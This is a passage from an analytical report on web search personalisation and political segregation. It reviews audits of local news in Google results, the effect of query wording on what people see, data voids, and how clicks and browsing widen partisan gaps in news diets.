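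However, the pattern held in an analysis that used each city's exact Republican vote share instead of three categories. For every additional ten points of Republican vote share, local news moved about 1.1 points to the right. The effect is probably real, but it is small and less certain than the abstract suggests.

### Local sites and familiar sites

The gap between cities came mainly from local news. If all five other users in a city saw a website, the sixth was 89 percentage points more likely to see it than if none of them did, after adjusting for how many users saw it nationwide. Location had about the same effect on Democratic, Republican and non-partisan users.

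It is less clear that the local websites differed in what they published. A local outlet's audience score partly reflects where the outlet is, so a search engine that simply showed each city its own newspaper would appear to sort people by ideology.

Matter and Hodler's checks with individual scales are consistent with this worry. The gap between cities for all websites was 0.86 with Robertson and colleagues' audience score alone, but 0.22 and not significant with a scale from paid raters. However, the raters' scale covered only 59% of the websites in the results, compared with 85% for the audience score, so it may have missed many local outlets. An audience score from Facebook, which covered 51%, also gave a small gap of 0.24. Someone would have to read the local articles to settle the question.

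Browsing history also affected the results, but hardly changed their politics. Users who had visited their preferred websites more than 150 times saw on average 0.56 more of those websites in their results than users with 50 visits or fewer, a substantial increase given that the average was about two. In the 2013 test, by contrast, a month of clicking on one news site did not raise its ranking. The results may differ because the newer users browsed for longer, because they visited websites directly, or because Google had had seven years to change its system.

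The websites that benefited were mostly popular and fairly centrist. Visits to the Washington Post, the New York Times and US News had some of the largest effects, while visits to Fox News had one of the smallest. Breitbart, Infowars and the Daily Caller never appeared in anyone's election results. A lift of a few places doesn't bring a website onto the first page if it starts far below it. CNN, by contrast, appeared 5,484 times for Democratic users and 5,625 times for Republican users.

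Democratic users saw national news that was 0.70 points further left than what non-partisan users saw. Republican users' national news was also further left, by 0.43 points, whereas a filter bubble would have shifted it right.

The Republican histories were also strange. The researchers chose the partisan websites by counting links in tweets from 2018, and the Republican list included El País, Der Spiegel and the Dutch broadcaster NOS. The Republican search terms, derived from phrases that members of Congress use, included "tire size" and "plus size". So Google may have had little chance to recognise these users as American conservatives, and the study is stronger evidence that location affects results than that partisan history has no effect.

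### From the preprint to the published paper

The conclusion changed somewhat over the years. The preprint, *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections* (Matter, Hodler and Ladwig, 2022), reported no ideological difference between the results of left-wing and right-wing users. A later discussion paper by Matter and Hodler still found segregation between locations "but not across users". The published version finds "only limited evidence" of segregation between users in the same location, a weaker claim than finding none. It also changes the wording on location from "evidence" to "strong evidence".

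The main analysis also changed between the preprint and the published paper. The preprint used individual searches and accounted for similarities within queries, much like the stricter analysis in the published appendix. The published main analysis combines each user's searches by day. The two approaches give gaps of similar size, so the choice mostly affects how certain the result looks.

The preprint also reports an average Jaccard index of 0.58 between two users' pages, which means that they shared about six results out of eight. No two users were identical, so nobody knows how much of the difference was tailoring and how much was noise.

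*Algorithmic Behaviors Across Regions* (2024), an audit of YouTube searches, included a measure of noise, which Matter and colleagues' study lacked. It ran identical twin bots in each location and used the difference within the less similar pair as that measure. If that study had also run twins and found an average index of 0.74 between them, for example, noise would account for 0.26 of the difference between users, and location and browsing history for only 0.16.

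Timing explains little of the 0.58, since Matter and Hodler found that even searches made within 36 seconds of each other had an average rank-biased overlap of only 0.61. But data centres, A/B tests and chance could still have made those pages differ. As a rough guide to the size of this noise, Damião and colleagues measured a difference of 0.12 (one minus rank-biased overlap) between pairs of Google users without any browsing history in 2024. If the noise was as large in 2020, it would account for about a third of the 0.39 difference between Matter and Hodler's near-simultaneous pages. The true share could be well above or below a third, because the two studies used different queries and weights, and one compared web addresses while the other compared whole websites.

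### Searches about Israel and Palestine

Location could matter more between countries, which differ in language and news media as well as politics. Damião and colleagues' *Digital Gatekeeping*, the source of that noise estimate, tested this in the spring of 2024 by having bots in Israel, Saudi Arabia, Brazil and New York run searches about the Israel-Palestine conflict on Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo.

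The study used three sets of bots. The first set differed only in location. The second added browsers set to the main language of each location, though the queries were mostly in English. The third added a browsing history from visiting 20 news articles. Some bots visited articles about the conflict, others visited articles on subjects such as films, health and recipes, and a few visited none, as a control.

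The table shows which layers had a statistically significant effect, along with what each company says about using people's browsing on other websites.

| Engine | Location alone | Location and language | Browsing history | Says it uses outside browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| DuckDuckGo | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Yahoo | No | No | No | Yes |

Damião and colleagues claim more in their summary than these tests support. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, location alone had a significant effect only on DuckDuckGo, yet they write that location significantly influences results. The only significant difference between queries about the conflict and ordinary ones such as "how to tie a tie" came from comparing DuckDuckGo bots with the same location and language. That difference reflects noise, but they say the conflict queries were tailored more.

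Google's results also varied with browsing history, which is more surprising because the bots had no Google accounts. For queries about the conflict, the results of two bots without a history differed by 0.12. The results of a bot that had read about the conflict differed from those of a bot without a history by 0.24, so the history accounts for about 0.12 of that difference.

However, reading about unrelated subjects had almost the same effect (0.22, or 0.10 after subtracting noise). If Google had been responding to the bots' interest in the conflict, reading about the conflict should have had a much larger effect than reading about other subjects. A simpler explanation is that Google treats a browser with cookies differently from one without, whatever the cookies are about. That would still seem inconsistent with Google's stated policy, but it wouldn't be political tailoring. The noise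 estimate is also unreliable, because each location had only two bots without a history.

The evidence of a conflict with policy is weaker for DuckDuckGo. Damião and colleagues say that its results also differed despite its promises, but the differences were not significant. Yahoo's results hardly changed, perhaps because the histories were too short to affect them.

To find out whether the differences were political, the team had GPT-4o and paid readers rate news articles as favouring Israel, favouring Palestine or neutral. The mix varied by country. On both Google and DuckDuckGo, pro-Palestinian articles made up a smaller share of the top three results than of the whole page. By GPT-4o's ratings, Google's top three had especially few pro-Palestinian articles in Israel and the United States. But GPT-4o rated far more articles neutral than the readers did, so the size of any lean depends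 heavily on who rates the articles.

These findings all come from a small set of queries. The team expanded ten topics from an organisation that investigates disinformation into the 27 queries about the conflict, with help from ChatGPT. Several are near-duplicates, such as "Ukraine provided weapons to Hamas" and "Ukraine provides weapons to Hamas". Many repeat contested claims, which is not how most people search for news. The bots with histories ran only ten of the 27, and the team chose those whose results had varied least by location. This choice makes it less likely that the team exaggerated the effects, but ten queries on one conflict are weak evidence about political searches in general.

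### Why audits of the 2024 election found so little

Before the 2024 US election, Makhortykh and colleagues found that location had only a limited effect on the ordinary links in Google and Bing results, though Google's news box varied more between states. In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) used bots in 15 counties and similarly found no notable difference between Republican and Democratic areas in how often each party appeared in the results.

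These findings may not contradict Matter and Hodler's, because an effect of one point in 200 is easy to miss. The audits also differed in ways that would make it harder to detect.

Makhortykh and colleagues searched from Google's own cloud servers, whose IP addresses websites can easily tell apart from those of home connections. Google may not have treated these searches as coming from residents of Columbus or Las Vegas, and so would have had less reason to show local news. They also searched from only three to six places, which were a poor sample of local politics. Dallas and Salt Lake City, for example, are Democratic-leaning cities in Republican states. If Google picks local news by city, comparing these cities with Los Angeles is a weak test of whether local politics affects results.

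Their measure was also less sensitive to local news. They used editorial ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check and recorded only whether an outlet leaned left or right, so a local newspaper that was unrated or labeled "least biased" would count as neither. They were also asking whether location changed the gap between the results for Democratic and Republican candidates, which is a slightly different question. A city's local newspaper would not change that gap if it appeared equally often for both candidates.

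The choice of queries could account for much of the remaining difference. Makhortykh and colleagues searched for candidates' names and general phrases such as "elections united states", and names are the kind of political query for which Kliman-Silver and colleagues found results to vary least. Matter and Hodler's trending searches included "curfew", "mask mandate" and "polling station", which all need a local answer. "Michigan election" and "Georgia recount" would also bring up newspapers from those states. An audit that ran both sets of queries from the same home connections could show how much of the disagreement comes from the queries.

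### Whether local news is a bubble or a service

People searching during an election often need local information. Voting rules differ by state, and a page about early voting in Georgia can mislead someone in Ohio. Google often localises results for these searches too little. In *Algorithmic Misjudgement in Google Search Results*, Perreault, Lee and colleagues (2024) collected 3.45 million results pages for 786 US locations before the 2022 midterm elections. When a state, county or local government website appeared, 71% of the time it was in results for a place that government doesn't serve. The websites for the right place usually ranked higher, which limits the harm.

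Local news is a harder case because it can carry a political lean as well as useful information. Matter and colleagues worry that people will see few websites that contradict their views, but they also note that the pattern resembles life before the web, when many people subscribed to the local newspaper. They compare Google with a version that doesn't tailor its results, so they can't say whether search has made people's news more or less segregated than it was before the web.

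Localisation also differs from a filter bubble in how it treats political minorities. A conservative in San Francisco gets San Francisco's news, which is more likely to challenge that person's views than reinforce them. About 41% of voters in Oklahoma City did not vote Republican in 2016, and local results would tilt away from the views of most of them. A system that tailored results to each person's politics would instead favour the views that person already holds.

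This makes the gap in results between Republicans and Democrats much smaller than the gap between Republican and Democratic cities. Matter and Hodler's Republican cities are on average 56% Republican, and their Democratic cities 26%. If two such cities are the same size and everyone else in them is a Democrat, the first has 68% of the pair's Republicans and 37% of its Democrats. If the first city's local news scores 4.31 points further right, the average Republican sees local news that is (0.68 − 0.37) × 4.31, or about 1.3 points, to the right of what the average Democrat sees, which is less than a third of the gap between the cities.

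Local news may make pages more moderate. In Matter and Hodler's data, local news had an average score of −14, against −77 for national news, so replacing a national outlet with a local one would usually move a page towards the centre, even in a Democratic city. Some of the gap in scores may be artificial, because the preprint counted missing ratings as zero and many scales don't include local outlets. A local newspaper with a score of −50 on one scale and no score on the other four would average −10.

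On this evidence, local news in search results is mainly a service to users, and its political effect is incidental. It would become more like a bubble where nearly everyone votes the same way and the local press reflects that, since few people there would get results that lean against their politics.

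## How the wording of a query shapes what people see

Sarah Presch, a digital marketer, searched Google for "link between coffee and hypertension" and then for "no link between coffee and hypertension". Both times, Google showed a featured snippet, a box at the top of the page that quotes a website to answer the query. The first snippet said caffeine may sharply raise blood pressure for a short time, and the second said it has no long-term effect. Both quotations came from the same Mayo Clinic article, according to a BBC report that The Financial Gazette reprinted.

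Google could do this without any information about Presch. A search engine built for relevance looks for text that matches the query, and the two queries matched different sentences. But people who already distrust coffee may be more likely to type the first query, and if so they will tend to see the warning.

Most of the audits described so far gave everyone the same queries. This isolates the effect of personalisation, but it means the audits could not have detected any difference in results that comes from liberals and conservatives wording their searches differently.

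Suppose that 30% of conservatives and 5% of liberals search for "illegal immigration", while everyone else searches for "immigration policy". Everyone who types the first query gets a page that scores +0.20, and everyone who types the second gets one that scores −0.10. An audit that gave both groups the same query would find no gap. Yet the pages conservatives see would score −0.01 on average and the pages liberals see −0.085, a gap of 0.075.

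That gap is the difference in how often the two groups use the loaded query (25 points) multiplied by the difference between the two pages (0.30). If either difference is close to zero, wording can create only a small gap between the groups.

### Whether views show in queries

*Searching differently* (van Hoof, Meppelink and colleagues, 2022) used a Dutch survey of 1,994 people to study how people word queries about immigration and climate change. The researchers coded the queries by hand, then used a statistical method called latent class analysis to sort people into types by the features their answers shared. The types were related to people's political positions, but differently for each issue.

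By contrast, *Google, How Should I Vote?* found no direct evidence of selective exposure in search queries. It asked a representative sample of Swiss citizens how they would search for information about retirement policies before they voted on them in 2024. The topic may explain the different result. Opposing sides on immigration use different terms, which signal their position, whereas people deciding how to vote on a pension reform may mostly want to know what it would do.

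In *The search query filter bubble*, Ekström, Madison and colleagues (2023) found a stronger relationship in an experiment in Sweden. They wrote queries on eight topics: abortion, benefits, climate change, sex equality, immigration, the nuclear family, Islam and taxation. Sixteen raters scored each query from 1 (left) to 7 (right), and the researchers kept six per topic. Another 54 people chose the query they would normally use from each set of six, then rated their attitudes to the topics. The researchers combined these attitude ratings into a single left-right score.

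People further to the right chose queries further to the right on every topic, and the relationship was statistically significant for all of them except Islam. For the other seven topics, models that included political leaning, age and sex explained between 12% and 39% of the variation. Ekström and colleagues attribute those percentages to political leaning, but politics alone explains somewhat less. The relationship was weaker when the researchers used people's own description of themselves as left or right, and was significant for only four topics (benefits, climate change, sex equality and taxation).

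The more serious problem is that participants had almost no neutral queries to choose from. On immigration, three of the six options scored between 2.5 and 2.9, including "immigration open society", and the other three scored between 5.6 and 6.1, including "immigration repatriation". Ekström and colleagues had first looked for real queries in Google Trends, which shows what people search for, but rejected most of them, such as "immigration 2021", as too neutral. At least two participants said they might not have used any of the queries on offer. The experiment therefore shows which loaded query people prefer when they have to pick one, but not how often they would search with loaded queries on their own.

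In one study from *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025), 768 participants rated their beliefs about six topics, such as nuclear energy and future crime rates, and wrote their own search query for each. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated which way each query leaned. Most queries did not lean either way, and the share that did ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic effects of the coronavirus.

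Beliefs and queries were still correlated on every topic, but only weakly (0.13 to 0.24). At 0.24, beliefs account for about 6% of the variation in the direction of queries. The correlation rose to 0.34, or about 12% of the variation, when 713 other participants each chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Leung and Urminsky's topics are mostly less partisan than the Swedish ones, which could explain part of the difference from Ekström and colleagues' results, but participants' freedom to write a neutral query probably explains much of it.

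Leung and Urminsky also looked at real searches made between the 2020 election and Joe Biden's inauguration. People in states with a higher Republican vote share were more likely to search for "Trump win" or "Trump won" than for the same phrases with Biden's name (the correlation across states was 0.53). But this compares states, not individuals, and some who typed "Trump won" may have been Democrats checking a claim they had heard.

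### Whether different words bring different pages

Ekström and colleagues next ran their 48 queries on Google and printed the first six results for each, leaving out the query. For each topic, 15 new raters ordered the six printed pages from most left-leaning to most right-leaning. Their order correlated fairly well with the lean of the queries (0.60).

This is good evidence of the effect's direction but weak evidence of its size. The raters had to rank the six pages for each topic even if the pages were nearly alike, and the researchers numbered the ranks from 1 to 6. Six pages that ran from slightly left to slightly right of centre would get the same numbers as six that ran from far left to far right.

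The two Swedish experiments together give a rough estimate of how well a person's politics would predict the lean of the results page. On immigration, people's left-right scores had a correlation of 0.54 with the queries they chose, and the queries had a correlation of 0.60 with the lean of the page. If politics affects the page only through the query, its correlation with the page is about 0.54 × 0.60, or 0.32. Politics would then predict about 10% of the variation in how the pages lean, even among people whom the experiment had steered towards loaded queries.

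*It matters how you google it* (2024) directly compared the effects of wording and personalisation by varying the queries and search histories of synthetic users on Google. It drew on earlier work linking particular queries about immigration and climate change to people's politics. Different queries led to substantially different sources, but different search histories did not.

That result fits the null findings on personalisation, but different sources don't necessarily have different politics. A search for the cost of immigration might return an economics institute, and one for the rights of refugees might return a charity, because the questions are different. The comparison with personalisation is also a little unequal. A query specifies exactly what someone wants, so almost any change of wording will alter the results page more than a synthetic history does.

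### The abortion searches

*Algorithmic Amplification of biases on Google Search* tried to separate the effects of wording and personalisation. In June 2022, 227 people, nearly all of them students at one American university, answered questions about abortion and wrote queries for eight scenarios. In one scenario, they had seen a social media post about a doctor who lost their license for performing an illegal abortion. Another, included for comparison, was about whether to wash chicken before cooking it. Participants ran four of their queries on their own computers and submitted the results.

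Students who opposed abortion and those who supported abortion rights got different titles, snippets and websites in scenarios about abortion, but not about chicken. Their queries were similar in meaning and style but used different words. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one thing's effect on another passes through a third, students' attitudes affected their search results through the words in their queries, with no significant direct effect.

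The researchers then ran the same queries on a lab computer with blank profiles. Differences in vocabulary affected the results about as much as before, so the effect did not depend on Google knowing who was searching.

Its findings about the politics of the sources are harder to interpret. The link between opposing abortion and getting right-leaning sources weakened with blank profiles. Opponents of abortion who searched on their own computers also got more low-credibility sources when they looked into a misleading claim, but that difference disappeared with blank profiles. The researchers conclude that search history affects the choice of sources more than wording does, which seems to contradict *It matters how you google it*.

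But besides using blank profiles, the lab searches took place at another time and on another machine, and news results about a fired doctor can change within days. The study ran no duplicate searches to measure this noise. The paper also reports that removing personalisation cut the share of variation its model explained from 0.5 to 0.3, although it had earlier given 0.3 for the model *with* personalisation. If the earlier figure is right, removing personalisation did not change the share explained.

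### When different queries lead to the same sources

Trielli and Diakopoulos (2020) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Partisan search behavior and Google results in the 2018 U.S. midterm elections*. Two weeks before the election, they asked people in California, Ohio and Texas which search terms they would use to learn about a Senate candidate. They excluded moderates and ran the other respondents' 1,878 distinct queries on Google the day before the vote, in a browser with no history.

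For each candidate, the overlap between liberals' and conservatives' queries was the number of queries they shared divided by the size of the smaller set. For the Democrat in California, liberals wrote 170 distinct queries and conservatives 195, and 29 appeared in both, so the overlap was 29/170, or 0.17. The search results overlapped much more. Of the 838 links that the liberal queries returned, 365 also came up for conservative ones, an overlap of 0.44.

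The averages for all six candidates were almost the same, at 0.171 for queries and 0.448 for results. When Trielli and Diakopoulos removed every query that both sides had written, the overlap in results fell by only 16%. Websites that appeared for just one side made up 4.2% of what liberals would have seen and 6.0% of what conservatives would have. Trielli and Diakopoulos call this a mainstreaming effect.

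The low overlap in queries may not be due to politics. People phrase things in many ways, so two groups of Texas liberals might also have shared only 17% of their queries. Trielli and Diakopoulos did not make that comparison, which would have served as a control, as duplicate accounts do in an audit of personalisation.

They did find that liberals and conservatives searched for different kinds of information about three of the six candidates. Liberals, for example, searched more often for the positions of Beto O'Rourke, the Democrat in Texas, while conservatives more often included the name of a website they wanted to reach. But neither kind of query is more left-wing than the other, so the wording gave Google little basis for showing the two groups results with different political slants.

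The difference between searching for candidates and searching for issues probably explains most of the apparent conflict between Trielli and Diakopoulos's findings and those of Ekström and colleagues. A search for "ted cruz" plus almost anything will return pages about Ted Cruz, and only so many websites cover a given candidate. Trielli and Diakopoulos suggest this explanation, along with the possibility that Google's quality standards let few websites through. "Immigration repatriation" and "immigration a gain" share only a broad topic, so the words that differ can affect the results much more. A better test of mainstreaming would run loaded queries that real people had written about issues, and score the results for political lean as well as overlap.

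### Loaded phrases on four search engines

The effect of a loaded phrase also depends on the search engine. For *The Role of Search Engines* (2025), Rönnback, Emmery and colleagues collected more than 1.5 million results on LGBTIQ+ issues from Google, Bing, Yandex and Mojeek, a small British engine with its own index. Local specialists wrote neutral queries, such as "gay rights", and negative ones, such as "gay agenda". Automated browsers with no history ran the queries through home internet connections in eight European countries in spring 2024.

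The team analysed only the 561,317 results from Britain, France and Germany, because its ratings came from NewsGuard, which did not cover the other languages. NewsGuard is a company that scores news websites for credibility and labels their politics. The table shows the share of results for queries about topics that came from websites NewsGuard has flagged for publishing disinformation.

| Engine | Neutral queries | Negative queries |
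|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Bing | Under 0.5% | Under 0.5% |
| Mojeek | 3% | 9% |
| Yandex | 2% | 14% |

Rönnback and colleagues conclude that the choice of engine matters most, followed by the polarity of the query, and that location and language matter much less. The engine's larger effect is clear on their main measure, the share of results from sources that were both partisan and low in credibility. This share was about 3% on Google and 26% on Mojeek, while negative wording raised it by only about three percentage points on Mojeek and Yandex.

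For disinformation, it is less clear whether the engine or the wording matters more. Switching from Google to Yandex raises disinformation by about two percentage points for a neutral query and 13 for a negative one. Switching from neutral to negative wording raises it by about one point on Google and 12 on Yandex. The two factors matter about equally, and mostly in combination. For the public as a whole, the engine also matters less than these differences suggest, because Google has over 90% of the market in many countries and Yandex has only about 4% in Europe.

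Wording moved results to the left as well as the right. Hostile queries about LGBTIQ+ topics brought up more right-leaning websites on Yandex and Mojeek, and slightly more on Google. Queries that attacked opponents of LGBTIQ+ rights, such as "chaya raichik is homophobic", brought up more left-leaning websites on all four engines.

### Data voids

A data void is a query for which few relevant pages exist, so whoever has used the phrase can dominate the results. A search for "climate change" matches millions of pages, and a search engine can put scientific institutions and major newspapers first. An unusual phrase coined by activists might match only 20 pages, nearly all written by the activists themselves, which leaves the search engine with hardly any reputable pages to move up. Activists can exploit this by publishing pages that use a new phrase and then encouraging people to search for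 it.

The wording of a query matters most in this situation. A person who hears the phrase from a friend and searches for it in good faith will find what looks like agreement among independent sources. Publishers can fill the void by writing about the phrase, but usually only after it has spread.

Rönnback and colleagues did not set out to study data voids, but their most extreme queries look like candidates. They gave each query a polarisation score by multiplying the average political lean of its results (from −1 to +1) by how far their credibility fell short of perfect:

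polarisation = lean × (1 − credibility / 100)

"Surgically mutilate trans confused kids" scored 0.65 on Mojeek, the highest of any query. Even if every rated result leaned right, a score that high means the average credibility was at most 35 out of 100. "Lgbt lobby" scored 0.42 on Yandex.

On Google, however, no query scored above zero. Since the team sent the same queries to all four engines, a data void cannot depend only on what people have published. A search engine with a larger index may find pages that others miss. It can also match the query more loosely, so that a phrase only activists use brings up medical and news sites on the same subject. Those results would be more credible, though they would match its wording less closely.

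The audit may also have missed some voids on Google, because NewsGuard mostly rates websites with sizeable audiences and obscure websites are most likely to fill a void.

### From narrow results to beliefs

Unlike the audits, Leung and Urminsky measured whether the results of loaded queries changed what people believed. They randomly assigned 1,658 participants to search Google for one of two opposite phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have started with similar beliefs.

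Afterwards, the groups differed on all six topics, by 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates, 0.50 for the coronavirus, 0.54 for gas prices, 0.69 for bitcoin, 1.08 for caffeine and 1.39 for nuclear energy. In a further test on caffeine, people who believed they had searched with different phrases but saw identical results did not differ, so the change in their views came from the results rather than the phrases.

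These effects are large, but they compare people at opposite extremes, and few people search that way. Only 17% of the queries that participants wrote about nuclear energy leaned either way. Even if every supporter's leaning query had said "good" and every opponent's had said "bad", wording would have separated the two groups by only about 0.24 standard deviations (0.17 × 1.39).

Another study measured 751 participants' beliefs about caffeine before and after they searched for information about it. Some wrote their own query, and the others all used "caffeine health benefits and risks". Among those who wrote their own, a one-point difference in belief before the search predicted a 0.64-point difference after it. With the balanced query, this fell to 0.55. Both groups mostly kept their initial beliefs. Leung and Urminsky estimated that the direction of the query accounted for 0.045 of the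 0.64, or about 7%.

Small changes in belief can still affect what people do. In a lab study of 346 Dutch students, 52% of those assigned to search for caffeine's benefits chose a caffeinated energy drink to take home, compared with 36% of those assigned to search for its risks.

These findings concern topics on which people are fairly open to persuasion. Leung and Urminsky chose caffeine partly for that reason, and they acknowledge that the effects may be more limited on polarised topics, where people resist evidence they dislike. Someone with firm views on abortion may see narrower results because of their wording without any effect on their beliefs, and may also reject pages that contradict their views. *Algorithmic Amplification of biases on Google Search* describes a study by Slechten and colleagues in which people whose results conflicted with their views were more likely to search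 again.

### Who is responsible

Ekström and colleagues call the effect of wording a "self-imposed filter bubble". In the terms of this report, it is closer to selective exposure, because the engine can show the same page to everyone who types the same query. "Self-imposed" also suggests a deliberate choice, but most people do not seem to be making one. In Leung and Urminsky's food and drink study, only 8% of participants said they had worded their query to confirm what they already believed. Excluding them lowered the correlation between beliefs and queries only from 0.34 to 0.31. People may not recognise their own motives, but someone who types "coffee health risks" can sincerely want to know whether coffee is healthy.

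The company that runs a search engine decides how literally to interpret a query, but the results may also reflect the choices of earlier searchers. The abortion study suggests that if opponents of abortion favour a certain phrase and then click on conservative websites, an engine that learns from clicks will rank those websites higher for the next person who uses the phrase. A liberal who used the phrase out of curiosity would then get the conservative results too. The study did not test this explanation.

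In the immigration example, the gap depended on both a difference in wording and a difference between pages, and removing either would close it. It therefore makes little sense to ask what percentage of the narrowing is the user's fault. It is more practical to ask who could prevent it and what the drawbacks would be.

Leung and Urminsky's experiments suggest that users are not well placed to correct for the effect of their own query wording. Asking people to run a second search did not weaken the link between their initial and final beliefs, though that test had only 130 participants. Asking them beforehand how the opposite query might have changed their views helped more, cutting the gap in belief between people who searched for caffeine's benefits and people who searched for its risks from 1.67 to 0.87 points on a seven-point scale. But few people will ask themselves that before an ordinary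 search.

Leung and Urminsky built a search engine that showed some participants results for their own query about caffeine, and showed others those results alternating with ones for "caffeine health risks and benefits". Participants weren't told about the change. Those who saw the mixture came away with more favourable beliefs about caffeine (4.72 against 4.22), and the two groups rated their results about equally useful and relevant. A test that showed only balanced results about age and thinking ability had a similar outcome. Leung told Scientific American it was encouraging that people can take in other perspectives when they see them.

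However, those two tests show that broader results move average beliefs, not that they bring people with opposite beliefs closer together. If most people's own queries return bad news about caffeine, adding good news will raise the average even if the optimists and pessimists stay as far apart as before. Only the comparison of 0.64 with 0.55 tests whether people moved closer together, and that improvement was modest.

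Still, search companies can compare the results of opposite queries, while each searcher normally sees only one set. The companies can also act on the differences. When Leung and Urminsky tried Microsoft's AI-assisted version of Bing, it turned "nuclear energy is good" into a search for the pros and cons of nuclear energy, though it did not treat every loaded query this way. The companies therefore have more responsibility than the phrase "self-imposed" implies, at least when searchers want a fair answer and don't realise that their wording has narrowed it.

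Broadening search results also has drawbacks. A pregnant woman who searches for "caffeine health risks" may have good reason to want only the risks, but her query looks the same as one from someone who has never considered the benefits. On some questions, such as Leung and Urminsky's example of where Barack Obama was born, one side is wrong. Broader results would dilute the misinformation for people whose queries assume the false answer, but could introduce it to people who would otherwise never have seen it.

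## What people click and how segregated their news becomes

A person who searches for "immigration" may see ten links, open one, and get the rest of the week's news without searching. Two people with similar results pages can therefore read very different news. To find out where the political differences arise, researchers have to record what the same people see, click and read.

### From the results page to the news diet

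The most complete study of this kind is *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, which appeared as a preprint in 2022 and in the journal Nature in 2023. Robertson, Green and colleagues surveyed Americans around the 2018 and 2020 elections and asked them to install a browser extension. They then measured three things:

- Exposure is what Google showed people. The extension saved the first results page of each search.
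- Follows are the results people went on to visit. In 2018 the team took these from participants' Google account histories, and in 2020 the extension tracked which browser tab was active.
- Engagement is every website people visited, whether or not a search led them there.

The extension saved pages from 102,114 searches by 275 people in 2018 and from 226,035 searches in 2020. A university news story by Stening (2023), *New research pushes back against charge that Google search engine creates partisan 'filter bubble'*, calls these "search results", but the preprint's tables show that they are whole results pages, averaging about 12 links each in 2018 and 16 in 2020. The news story also gives the number of people in 2020 as 418, while the preprint gives 459.

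The team gave each news website an audience score from −1 (left) to +1 (right) and weighted links near the top of results pages more heavily. The table shows the preprint's figures for the gap between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat. It also shows how much of the average participant's news came from unreliable sites, mostly those that NewsGuard scores below 60 out of 100.

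| Stage | Partisan gap, 2018 | Partisan gap, 2020 | Unreliable share, 2018 | Unreliable share, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.062 | 0.037 | 2.05% | 0.72% |
| Follows | 0.106 | 0.096 | 2.36% | 2.03% |
| Engagement | 0.206 | 0.134 | 3.03% | 1.86% |

The partisan gap grew at each step in both years. In 2020, the exposure gap was slightly larger than the difference between the scores of the Washington Post and the New York Times, and the engagement gap matched the difference between those of Fox News and Breitbart.

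Robertson and colleagues conclude that people engage with partisan news mainly because of their own choices, not Google's ranking. The figures support this for people's news reading as a whole. The gap in exposure was only about 30% as large as the gap in engagement, and people reached most of the news they read without Google.

The evidence is weaker for clicks on Google itself. If people had clicked by position alone, regardless of source, the partisan gap in what they clicked would have been roughly the same as the gap in what they saw. In 2018, the gap in what they saw was 58% as large as the gap in what they clicked, so more than half of the difference in clicks was already present in the search results. In 2020, the figure was 39%.

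The 2020 comparison is more reliable, because the extension recorded exposure and follows over nearly the same period. The 2018 account histories began before people installed the extension, so they include clicks on results pages that it did not record.

### Party, age and wording

The team used regressions to check whether other factors could explain the gap in exposure. They first controlled for age, race, gender, education and interest in news, then for the text of people's queries, summarised with a statistical method that scores words by how often they occur together. The gap, measured as the coefficient for strong Republicans minus the one for strong Democrats, shrank after they added these controls.

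| Controls | Gap in exposure, 2018 | Gap in exposure, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.054 | 0.038 |
| Age and other characteristics | 0.035 | 0.022 |
| Those and query text | 0.030 | 0.012 |

According to the preprint's discussion, people's choice of queries largely explains the small differences in exposure. In both years, however, adding the other characteristics to the model removed more of the gap than adding the queries did. Queries might have removed more if the team had added them first, because older people may also search for different things. Adding query wording raised the share of variation the model explained from 15% to 34% in 2018 and from 8% to 19% in 2020, so wording clearly affected what people saw, but much of that variation had little to do with party.

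Age made more difference than party. In 2018, people aged 65 and over saw news that scored 0.092 further right than what people aged 18 to 24 saw, or 0.115 with all the controls. In 2020 the difference was 0.060, or 0.036 with all the controls. A search engine that tailored results by age could produce this pattern, and so could differences in wording that were not reflected in the nine numbers summarising each person's queries. Wording is the more likely explanation, because the 2012 experiments found that the age on a Google account had no effect.

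With all controls included, strong Republicans followed links that scored further right than those independents followed, by 0.085 in 2018 and 0.063 in 2020. The preprint reports both differences as significant, but the 2020 difference is significant only at the 10% level. Strong Democrats hardly differed from independents in the links they followed, but the news they read in their overall browsing was further left, by 0.097 in 2018 and 0.031 in 2020 (the 2020 difference is again significant only at the 10% level).

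### Unreliable news

The preprint's tables show that its exposure figures for unreliable news are shares of news links, although its text describes them as shares of results pages. The share of results pages with at least one link to unreliable news was 2.46% in 2018 and 1.18% in 2020.

Strong Republicans read more unreliable news than independents did. In 2018, they visited unreliable sites about 3.6 times as often, adjusted for demographics. But Google did not show them significantly more unreliable news once demographics and queries were controlled for, so the difference in reading must have come mostly from what people did elsewhere on the web.

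Clicks on unreliable results are harder to draw conclusions from because there were so few. Participants followed only 195 such links in total in 2020, and about 7% of participants, or some 33 people, accounted for 90% of those clicks. The habits of a few people could therefore change any comparison between the parties.

### Why exposure is not purely Google's doing

Christo Wilson, one of the researchers, told Stening that the team had "just never found this effect" of Google strongly personalising results by party. That is a fair summary of their audits, but the browsing study did not test personalisation directly. Its extension saved the page each person got, but not the page that someone with no history would have got for the same query. The study therefore doesn't justify treating exposure as the search engine's contribution and follows as the user's.

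The gap in exposure therefore combines every possible cause, including wording, location, past clicks and chance. If Google had learned from years of clicks to rank Fox News slightly higher for some Republicans, the 0.062 would include that effect, and nobody could separate it from the rest.

The total limits how large each cause can be on average, unless some causes cancel out. Replacing one link in ten on every strong Republican's page could produce a gap of 0.06. However, the average covers every search that returned scored news, including searches about sport or celebrities. If Google tailored only political searches, and those were one in five of the searches covered, a gap of 0.15 on political pages would add 0.03 to the average.

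Users' choices can also affect what they see. In *Adapting the Selective Exposure Perspective to Algorithmically Governed Platforms*, Slechten and colleagues tracked people looking for social and political information on Google, from the first query until they were satisfied. The researchers altered the rankings, but participants still searched in ways that fit their prior beliefs. One way to do this is to search again when the results conflict with those beliefs.

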